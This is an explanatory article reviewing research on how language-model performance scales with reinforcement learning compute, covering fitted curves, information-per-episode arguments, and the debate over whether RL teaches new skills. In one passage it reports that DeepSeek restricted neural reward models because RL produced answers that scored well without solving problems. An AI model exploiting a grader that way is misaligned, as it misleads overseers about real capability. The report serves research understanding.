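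Cursor's Composer 1.5 comes closest to a new test of the half-slope rule, though the public account is second-hand. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that this later training used more compute than pretraining the base model. At o1's slope, a 20-fold increase (1.3 tenfolds) should multiply the odds of success by about 2.5, enough to raise a score of 40% to 62%. But Composer 1.5 also writes thinking tokens before it acts, so a fair test would need to compare the two models at the same token budget.

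## What do controlled experiments find about reinforcement learning compute?

Several research groups have trained many models with RL, changing only the method, the model size or the amount of pretraining to isolate the effect of each, which OpenAI's charts can't do. In all these experiments, the score rises fairly predictably with the logarithm of RL compute over some range. The slope differs a great deal between set-ups, and even between two stretches of the same run.

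### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) The model learned to solve maths problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave it 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, let it try each one 16 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

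score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*),

where *C* is the RL compute so far and *R*₀ is the score before RL. *A* is the ceiling, which the score approaches however long the run continues. *M* is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* is the steepness, and a larger *B* packs the same gain into a smaller multiplication of compute.

For ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, the fit gave a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. By the formula, the model has made half of its total gain from RL at 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% at about 8,000 and 99% at 25,420. The first tenfold increase in compute after the midpoint therefore adds nearly half of the total gain, and the next adds about 1%.

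OpenAI's scores for o1 and o3 rose steadily over four tenfold increases in compute, which a single curve as steep as this one could not produce. OpenAI may have kept raising the ceiling with new tasks or longer reasoning, so that its chart joins several curves end to end. AIME problems may also vary more in difficulty than the test problems here, which would spread the rise over a wider range of compute.

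Changes to the set-up moved all three parameters:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Growth in compute from 50% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 3.1 times |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 3.2 times |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 3.6 times |
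| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 3.8 times |
| Training on maths and code, score on code | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 | 7.5 times |

Longer answers and bigger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but each also more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint of the curve. A developer who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours would have concluded that both changes were harmful. Some of the gain from longer answers comes from inference compute, as may also have happened with o1. The larger model passed the smaller model's best score with one-sixth of the RL compute.

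Epoch AI had expected better methods to steepen the RL curve, and these experiments partly test this. In GRPO, the common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program rewards each attempt by how it compares with the others. When Khatri and colleagues ran GRPO in the form that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had used, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because the model's answers had grown so long that too many hit the length limit before finishing. This instability was a bigger problem for GRPO at scale than any difference in slope.

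The cleanest measurement of steepness comes from a test in which the researchers put older components back into their own recipe, one at a time, and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The steepness was 1.77 with the learning rule of DAPO, a close descendant of GRPO, and 2.01, or 14% higher, with the researchers' preferred rule. Both versions were approaching nearly the same ceiling. To go from half to 90% of its gain, the model needs 3.0 times the compute with the preferred rule and 3.5 times with DAPO's. Even this difference is uncertain, because the fitted steepness in the researchers' longest run varied between 1.56 and 1.70 depending on which part of the run they fitted, and they say that its error margin is difficult to estimate.

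Some improvements raised the ceiling instead. In a weaker version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The less exact arithmetic had caused small mismatches between the copy of the model that wrote the answers and the copy that learned from them. Once the other improvements were in place, this fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Better methods did help, but a 14% gain in steepness is much less than the doubling that RL would need to match inference on the o1 charts. Khatri and colleagues did not test better and more varied training tasks, the change Epoch AI considered most important.

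Khatri and colleagues also tested the formula's predictions by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later scores fell close to the curve. This test is weaker than it sounds because, according to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so little improvement remained to predict. The result does favour a curve with a ceiling, though, since a power law fitted to the same stretch forecast an eventual score of 100%, while the model levelled off near 65%.

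### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

A power law can still fit well over a shorter stretch. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems with GRPO. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated each configuration three times. Their measure is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, which they call the test loss (it has nothing to do with pretraining loss). It follows

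share wrong = *E* × *C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is the RL compute in FLOPs and *E* is a constant for each model. The rate *k* depends on the number of parameters *N*:

*k* = *K* / (1 + *N*₀ / *N*).

*K* is the fastest rate that any size could reach, and *N*₀ is the size at which a model learns at half that rate. For the base models, one fit gave *K* = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 13 billion parameters. Those two numbers imply the following:

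| Parameters | Rate *k* | Mistakes removed by each tenfold of RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Limit | 0.135 | 27% |

Model size has a very large effect on the gain from RL compute between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, but the effect weakens beyond that. With ten times the RL compute, a 72-billion-parameter model that solves half the problems would gain about 12 percentage points, a little less than the 16 points on OpenAI's charts. A 7-billion-parameter model starting from the same score would gain 5. Estimates of the value of RL based on small open models would therefore be much too low for large ones.

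The levelling-off is less certain than the rise. Tan and colleagues had no Qwen2.5 model above 72 billion parameters, so the evidence for it depends on the bend between the two or three largest sizes. Fitting the same data a second way also gave a *K* of 0.152 and an *N*₀ of 17 billion. However, they predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's learning rate quite closely from the smaller models alone.

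Their formula sets no limit on improvement, because the share of wrong answers would keep shrinking towards zero. Tan and colleagues recognise this, and in an appendix they fit a more general version in which that share falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor that depends on model size. The simple power law then describes the steep middle of the curve. This agrees with what Khatri and colleagues found over longer runs.

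Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models and got the same form of curve, which they took to mean that the scaling depends on the learning process rather than the architecture. The form may be general, but the size of the gain differed between models. With identical RL settings, each tenfold increase in compute removed about 21% of the mistakes of the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 16% of those of the Llama model of about the same size. The developers pretrained and prepared these two models differently, so the base model affects the gain from RL compute as well as the starting score.

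The gains were also mostly limited to maths. Scores improved on other maths tests, from easy word problems to AIME, but barely changed on writing code and graduate-level science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A slope measured on the kind of problem a model trained on is a poor guide to the slope on a broad capability index.

They found that repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no measurable harm if the total amount of training stayed the same, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A few attempts per problem worked better when compute was limited, while 32 worked better when it was plentiful because they gave the model a more reliable signal to learn from. Khatri and colleagues found that varying the number of attempts from 8 to 32 made little difference when the total batch stayed fixed, so the best number is still an open question. A 2026 study by Zhoujun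 Cheng and colleagues examines how developers should scale the compute for these attempts.

### What pretraining contributes

In a family like Qwen2.5, size and pretraining quality tend to go together, so an experiment on finished models can't separate their effects. Researchers have to pretrain many models themselves to do that, which is very expensive with ordinary text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead.

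Shen and colleagues pretrained models in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. The games were written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning that listed several ways the game might continue before choosing a move. They ran RL on four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from copies with different amounts of pretraining, 36 combinations in all. In RL, each model attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

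On puzzles of middling difficulty, their results fit a joint law for pretraining and RL:

score = *f*(pretraining loss) + *g* × (log₁₀ *C* − 20),

where *C* is the RL compute in FLOPs. The first term is the level, the score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL, and it depends only on how well the base model predicts moves. The second is the familiar straight line, with *g* the gain per tenfold.

For the level, the fitted formula is *f* = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × loss). Shen and colleagues fitted a similar curve to the scores before RL. Together they give:

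| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

A 0.05 drop in the loss corresponds to a gain of 7 points before RL and 19 points after it. Pretraining that looks only moderately useful in tests before RL can therefore be much more useful after it. The loss also predicted the score better after a lot of RL than after a little. The rank correlation (how closely two orderings agree) strengthened from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to 0.99 at 10²⁰.

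The gain per tenfold, *g*, rises by 1.6 to 1.9 points with each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens and by 0.4 to 1.4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The effect of data is clearly larger, but *g* is much noisier than the level. The pattern partly broke down on easier puzzles, because the strongest models already had near-perfect scores. Shen and colleagues present the straight line as a local approximation to the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues, and warn that it does not mean RL can improve a model without limit.

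RL had much less effect on the score with 16 attempts. That score rose in the smallest model, stayed almost flat in the larger ones and in some cases dropped slightly, while extra pretraining often raised it more. Raising a model's success rate on a puzzle from 20% to 60% per attempt barely changes its 16-attempt score, because at 20% it already succeeds at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time. A flat 16-attempt score does mean that RL let the model solve few puzzles it couldn't solve before, which matters for the dispute over whether RL teaches a model anything new. Meta and Cursor both saw the 16-attempt score rise in their own, far larger models.

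To test this outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on text rich in mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on maths problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the pretraining tokens. These results are encouraging, but they come from one model of one size, and the researchers call them early evidence. They did not work out the best budget for the maths model.

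### Splitting a training budget

For chess, Shen and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. They counted the usual six operations per parameter for each pretraining token and ten for each RL token. The extra four are two to generate the attempt and two to compare it with an earlier copy of the model. They then used the joint law to score hundreds of possible splits at each compute budget, for models of many sizes.

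The best share of compute for RL was about 20% at the total compute where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. The share also rose in the actual runs, from 5% to 32% along the best results for the 20-million-parameter model. When total compute is small, a poorly pretrained model gains so little from RL that more pretraining helps more. As compute grows, pretraining uses up most of its easy gains, so a larger share goes to RL.

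There is a simple rule behind such shares. When a score rises by *s* points per tenfold, the gain from one more FLOP is proportional to *s* divided by the FLOPs already spent. At the best split, a FLOP must be worth the same in either stage, or the developer could do better by moving it. This gives

RL share = *s*(RL) / (*s*(RL) + *s*(pretraining)).

The rule can also be used to infer relative gains from the best split of compute. If RL's best share is 20%, a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and if it is 28%, about 2.6 times as much. These ratios ignore the compute used for fine-tuning between the two stages. Ord's guess of three times falls inside that range, but this is weak confirmation because chess pretraining behaves differently from language pretraining. In the chess models, ten times the data removed about 79% of the penalty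 for having too little of it, compared with 48% in the 2022 formula for text.

A developer doesn't need to hit the best RL share of compute exactly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points for pretraining and 10 for RL, so that the best RL share is 25%. Using 10% for RL would lower the score by 1.6 points, and using half would lower it by 2.3. Shen and colleagues likewise found the score almost flat around its peak, so the upward trend in the best share is better supported than any particular percentage. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If the best shares for language models are similar to those for chess, DeepSeek gave RL much less compute than the best split would have.

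Zhenting Qi and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the gains from later training can level off as developers add more pretraining and more RL. Shen and colleagues think the joint law explains this. Under that law, the loss sets the level after RL, so the diminishing returns to pretraining carry over to the final score. The gains could therefore level off even if the two stages don't interfere with each other.

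### Agents that learn from scratch

Researchers used RL to train agents to play games from scratch before they applied it to language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, trained such agents on the space shooter Starpilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. The agents had no pretraining and wrote no chains of thought, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

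Zheng and colleagues trained separate agents for each compute budget, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with settings suited to each. This avoids a weakness of the other experiments and OpenAI's charts, where all the scores on a curve come from copies saved along a single run. In Starpilot, for example, the best batch size grew about 2.5 times with each tenfold increase in compute. That fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that small batches perform well early in training but level off at a lower score.

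The researchers rated the agents with Elo, the system chess federations use to rank players. Because both games are single-player, they had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and, for each pair of agents, counted a win for the one that scored higher on a level. The rating of the best agent at each compute budget rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A 241-point lead means winning about 80% of the time. The ordinary game score did not follow such a line, and in Craftax it did not fit one even within the range of the data, so the straight-line trend depends partly on the measure used.

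The straight line also ran out of accuracy quite soon. Zheng and colleagues fitted it up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and then trained agents with 100 times as much:

| Game | Rating at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Rating at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Gain | Gain expected from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1,103 | 1,312 | 210 | 241 |
| Craftax | 2,063 | 2,186 | 123 | 224 |

Both agents finished about 80 points below the forecast, and in Craftax the last tenfold increase brought little more than half the expected gain. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0% of the maximum, against a previous best of 20.6%, although it also played over 30 times as many frames.

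At one point in Craftax, a smaller network did better than a larger one when both got more compute. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were losing the skill of fighting enemies as they learned the more rewarding skill of finding the way into a dungeon. Replacing a skill takes less capacity than adding one, so the smaller network could use the compute it saved on each step to play more. They conclude that no single scaling law is likely to hold for every RL environment.

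### The distance to frontier models

Tan et al., Shen et al. and Zheng et al. used RL budgets of roughly 10²⁰ FLOPs or less, while pretraining Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴. The longest run by Khatri et al. is closer to the scale used in practice. It took as many chip-hours as the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on newer chips but with a much smaller model.

Prediction errors grow with the distance extrapolated, even within these experiments. When Shen and colleagues predicted single held-out runs from the rest, the typical error was 1.9 points. When they predicted every run of their largest model from runs of the three smaller ones, the error was 4.8 points, although the step in model size was only half an order of magnitude.

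## Why might reinforcement learning gain less from each tenfold?

On OpenAI's charts, scores rise about half as fast with RL compute as with inference compute. A month before he measured that slope, Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a unit of compute gives a model far less information to learn from in RL than in pretraining, which is a reason to expect poor returns from RL.

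### One bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the right one, from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Specifying one of them takes about 16 bits, so that is the most the model can learn from each token. A model that already knows how common each token is can gain about 11 bits. One that can also guess much of the text from its context gains about 3, the figure Ord uses for most of pretraining.

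In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole episode before it learns anything. The average information in the result depends on the chance of success, *p*:

bits = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*).

At a success rate of 50%, either result carries exactly one bit. At 90%, a success carries only 0.15 bits because it is no surprise. A failure carries 3.32 bits but happens one time in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. These are the figures for episodes of 10,000 tokens:

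| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per token | Information per token in pretraining, relative to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 64,000 times |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 times |

Ord considers 10,000 tokens per attempt a reasonable guess for the time of o1, because the first DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on an AIME problem. For the long agent tasks on which METR tested o3, he guesses a million output tokens per attempt, which would give less than one bit of information per million tokens. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

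*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, gives a figure near the bottom of that range. If RL delivers so few bits, a model should need few parameters to store them. The researchers tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on instead. On maths problems, RL with the smallest possible add-on, about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, worked as well as RL on all the parameters.

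The same researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL training used 5.3 million episodes. At one bit each, that is at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over that run. So little information can evidently produce a large gain on one kind of task.

### From a fixed handicap to a flatter line

Ord at first connected the low information yield with the shallow RL slope. A reader objected that a constant handicap can't change a slope. If RL needs 30,000 times the compute of a more efficient method for the same effect, then

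score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C* / 30,000) = (*a* − 4.5*b*) + *b* × log₁₀(*C*),

where *C* is the RL compute. The whole line moves 4.5 tenfolds to the right, and each further tenfold still adds *b*. Ord agreed that his explanation wasn't quite the right shape for the result.

For the line to be flatter, the handicap must grow as RL compute grows. Ord found a way for this to happen, because episodes often lengthen during RL. Suppose their length is proportional to the number of training steps so far, *n*. The compute used up to step *n* is then proportional to 1 + 2 + … + *n*, which is about *n*²/2. The number of steps therefore grows only as the square root of compute, and 100 times the compute pays for 10 times the steps. If the score rises by *b* for each tenfold increase in steps,

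score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*) = *a*′ + (*b*/2) × log₁₀(*C*),

and the slope against compute is half the slope against steps. In pretraining, a token costs the same throughout, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to compute and the line keeps its full slope. More generally, if episode length grows as *n*^*k*, the slope is *b*/(*k* + 1).

Ord took the premise from DeepSeek's chart of the average response length, which he read as rising in a straight line from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. (He called them episodes, but each step consisted of 512 attempts.) That line doesn't start at zero, so the length isn't strictly proportional to the number of steps. Adding up the tokens along it gives this:

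| Share of the compute used by step 8,000 | Step reached | Response length | Growth in steps for the last tenfold of compute | Slope as a share of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71 | 575 | | |
| 1% | 497 | 1,030 | 7.0 times | 85% |
| 10% | 2,240 | 2,880 | 4.5 times | 65% |
| 100% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 3.6 times | 55% |

So only late in the run does the slope fall towards half of what it would have been with episodes of constant length. Over the last two tenfold increases in compute combined, it is about 60% of that value.

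DeepSeek's run also shows that the developer partly controls response length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum response from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both response length and score jumped. Ord's derivation includes the compute that longer episodes use but leaves out the gain from the extra inference compute.

Other runs don't follow the straight line. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that average lengths settled at around 9,000 tokens in a run called Light-R1 and around 5,000 in DAPO's, both well below the maximum. *Rank-R1* (2025) reports no noticeable growth when a model learned to rank search results, perhaps because the task needs little reasoning. Once the length has settled, compute grows in proportion to steps, and Ord's mechanism no longer reduces the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The mechanism should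 matter most where developers keep moving to longer tasks, as they do with agents.

Even if the lengthening were perfectly proportional, the mechanism would explain only a factor of two. Ord estimated that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, so part of the difference would remain unexplained. He was unsure of the derivation, which he said rested on a couple of biggish assumptions. The reader who raised the objection thought the effect was real but guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining.

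That reader suggested two further causes. As a model approaches a perfect score on its training tasks, each result carries less information, although pretraining has a similar problem with text that the model already predicts well. The model can also overfit to a limited set of tasks, so that later episodes improve it less on other tasks. RL budgets started so small that developers could multiply compute more cheaply than they could commission good tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to pay for good tasks, and the gain from each tenfold should recover somewhat.

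### What the bits are worth

Ord acknowledged that a count of bits is an upper limit on how much a model can learn, and doesn't measure how much it actually learns. He also pointed out that some bits matter more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is worth very little.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, puts more weight on that difference. He at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but was puzzled by how quickly RL works. He writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many. His explanation is that most pretraining bits are irrelevant to success and obscure the useful ones. Predicting a particular word in the middle of a solution,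 he argues, has little to do with whether the solution works, whereas the single bit from an RL episode is entirely about success.

Millidge supports this by comparing RL with training on a model's own successful attempts token by token, as in pretraining. This method gives thousands of times more bits from the same text, so on Ord's count it should easily beat RL. Millidge reports that it works less well in practice. He gives no figures and presents this as common experience among people who train models, but it's good evidence that bits per token is a poor measure of learning.

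By his account, RL is also limited in what it can teach. A few well-aimed bits can make a small, precise change to a model that is already close to being able to do a task, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore put more effort into mid-training, which is further pretraining on material that resembles the RL tasks, so that some of the model's attempts succeed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Millidge, Schulman and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed why RL had worked better than most people expected a year earlier. According to 网易's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, Millidge said that mid-training on synthetic reasoning data already takes a model about 80% of the way to the final RL checkpoint.

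O'Neill suggested that the success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL. Averaging over dozens of tasks turns these jumps into steady progress, as it does for repeated sampling, so the information in each episode would be only one influence on the slope.

Developers can also try to get more than one bit from an episode. If a grader marked ten separate parts of an answer pass or fail, the limit would rise to ten bits, and the 30,000-fold gap at 10,000 tokens would shrink to 3,000-fold. The actual gain would be smaller because the parts tend to succeed or fail together. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial-credit score, however finely graded.

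Extra bits of feedback help only if they are accurate, and graders also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are models trained to score answers, for its reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale RL produce answers that scored well without solving the problem. It did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage, because longer use led to the same kind of exploitation.

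Choosing better tasks is a safer way to get more information from each episode. Dwarkesh Patel argues in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay on bits per sample that RL learns well only within a band of success rates far above 1%, which is why it benefits so much from a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks. Keeping the success rate near 50% instead of 90% doubles the information per episode. That gain is tiny next to a factor of 30,000, but it can still affect how much capability each tenfold increase in compute adds. If the tasks stay fixed and the success rate rises from 50% to 99% during a run, the information per episode falls to a twelfth of what it was, and later tenfold increases add less.

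Ord suggested that RL has succeeded despite its shortage of information because the shortage limits how broadly a model improves, not how good it can get at particular tasks. The model would become very good at the tasks developers choose, but improve less on everything else than it would have with pretraining. Millidge agrees that the gains are uneven, but argues that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only appears to because predicting text involves an enormous variety of tasks. The experiments of Tan and colleagues fit this view, since the gains from RL on maths barely carried over to coding or science.

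### Sharpening or discovery

The few bits of information that RL provides could be enough for large gains if the base model already had the abilities and RL only had to bring them out. Researchers disagree about whether that is all RL does.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on maths, code and questions about images. Each model had up to hundreds of attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the RL versions did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the maths set Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts.

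In a hypothetical example of this, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 40. RL raises the chance to 60% on 50 of those 60 problems and reduces it to zero on the other ten.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 16 | 34% | 50% |
| 128 | 60% | 50% |

RL has made the model ten times as good at first attempts while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. At 16 attempts, it still does better than it did before RL, as Meta's and Cursor's models did.

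Wrong reasoning sometimes ends in the right number, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they examined. They also found that the base models could already produce the RL models' solutions, whereas training on a stronger model's answers added new ways of reasoning.

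If RL only sharpens the base model, the first-attempt score can't rise above the share of problems that the base model can solve in many attempts. Yue and colleagues estimate this limit using the base model's score at 256 attempts. Each tenfold increase in RL compute would move the first-attempt score closer to the limit, and the gains would shrink to zero as the score approached it. Only more pretraining, or examples from a better model, would raise the limit.

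Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue by contrast that RL can build new skills by combining old ones. To take an invented example, a model that can reverse a word and double each of its letters might learn through RL to do one after the other. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained to combine skills on one task could also combine them on another, where it had never practised combinations, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this effect. In their tests, as the number of attempts grew, RL's advantage shrank on easy problems but widened greatly on difficult ones, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw.

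On this view, RL can improve a model beyond what the base model now scores with any number of attempts. The limit is whatever the model could do by combining its basic skills, which may be far higher, and more RL compute can keep producing gains as long as developers supply tasks that require harder combinations of those skills.

A controlled test by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, supports parts of each view. They invented a number system with scrambled symbols, so that a model of 1.5 billion parameters couldn't rely on maths it had already learned. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Worked examples taught the model to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, on problems of two to five steps. RL then used problems of six to nine steps, on which the models scored as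 follows:

| Strategies taught before RL | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 steps which one suited each problem. After that it improved more slowly, by making fewer mistakes within a strategy. A model that knew only one strategy never discovered the other. Training on problems no harder than the worked examples brought no improvement within a strategy. A plausible reason for an RL curve to start steeply and then flatten is that the model quickly learns to choose among methods it already knows, and then needs harder tasks to improve further.

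Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems that chain several parts together. When the worked examples included chains of two parts, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. They describe this as "in tension" with Yuan's result. Perhaps a model needs some initial ability to combine parts before RL can improve it, and Yuan's models had that ability while the models that saw no chained examples did not.

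Two other studies found a similar limit. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL greatly improved separate maths skills, but models combined them reliably only when the skills were closely related, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results in programming. A 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to simulate bouncing objects could combine skills without having practised the combination, but it failed when the motion was qualitatively different.

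The information argument helps explain where that boundary lies. DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, 56% of groups contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 6,000 does, and the compute used on the rest is wasted. RL can teach the model to solve such a problem only if practice on easier ones first raises its chance of success. Patel says this is why RL seems only to draw out what the base model already has, and notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found moves new to human players by practising against opponents of its own strength.

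The dispute is therefore about how much practice at one level of difficulty helps at the next. Most of the evidence comes from short RL runs on models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that new abilities do seem to emerge from longer RL on demanding problems. How this happens is, in their view, perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

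## How much of the progress in reasoning models is due to reinforcement learning?

Reasoning models received more RL and also use longer chains of thought, so their score gains over the ordinary models they succeeded reflect both changes. Outside researchers have tried to separate the two effects by comparing models at equal token counts or at equal pretraining loss. RL's own contribution looks small at equal token counts but much larger at equal pretraining loss, mainly because the second comparison doesn't control for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate.

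### Two Claude models at the same length

In October 2025, Ord compared two Anthropic models that probably share a base. He assumed that Anthropic had built Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which most users call Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them and measured how far below the line the older model fell. That gap is the gain from RL at an equal token count. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

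| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, 30 times the tokens brought 28 points, so a gain of 6 points is equivalent to doubling the tokens. The figure for the mock AIME is less reliable, because the older model scored near the bottom of the scale, where the relationship can't be a straight line. Ord found that using an S-shaped curve for that test narrowed the gap between the direct gain and the gain from longer reasoning, but the direct gain was still much smaller.

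Figures that Anthropic published fourteen months later support the pairing. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, the two models have the same pretraining loss, 0.279. Two different base models could share a loss, so this doesn't prove that the two models have the same base. If 3.7 Sonnet did have the better base, pretraining would account for some of the 6 points, and the direct gain from RL would be even smaller.

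RL also deserves some credit for the 28 points, since it taught the model to use long chains productively. How much depends on what the older model would score if it were made to write 30 times as much, which Ord didn't know. Suppose the older model scores 50% at its usual length, and the newer one scores 56% at that length and 84% at 30 times the length. If the older model could reach only 52% with 30 times the tokens, RL accounts for 32 points of the 34-point gain. If it could reach 75%, RL accounts for 9. In *s1*, forcing a model to continue brought a modest gain that soon levelled off, which suggests the first case is closer to the truth. Most of the gain can therefore come from longer reasoning and still require RL.

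### What the step was worth in pretraining compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of models such as the GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the ordinary model's pretraining compute.

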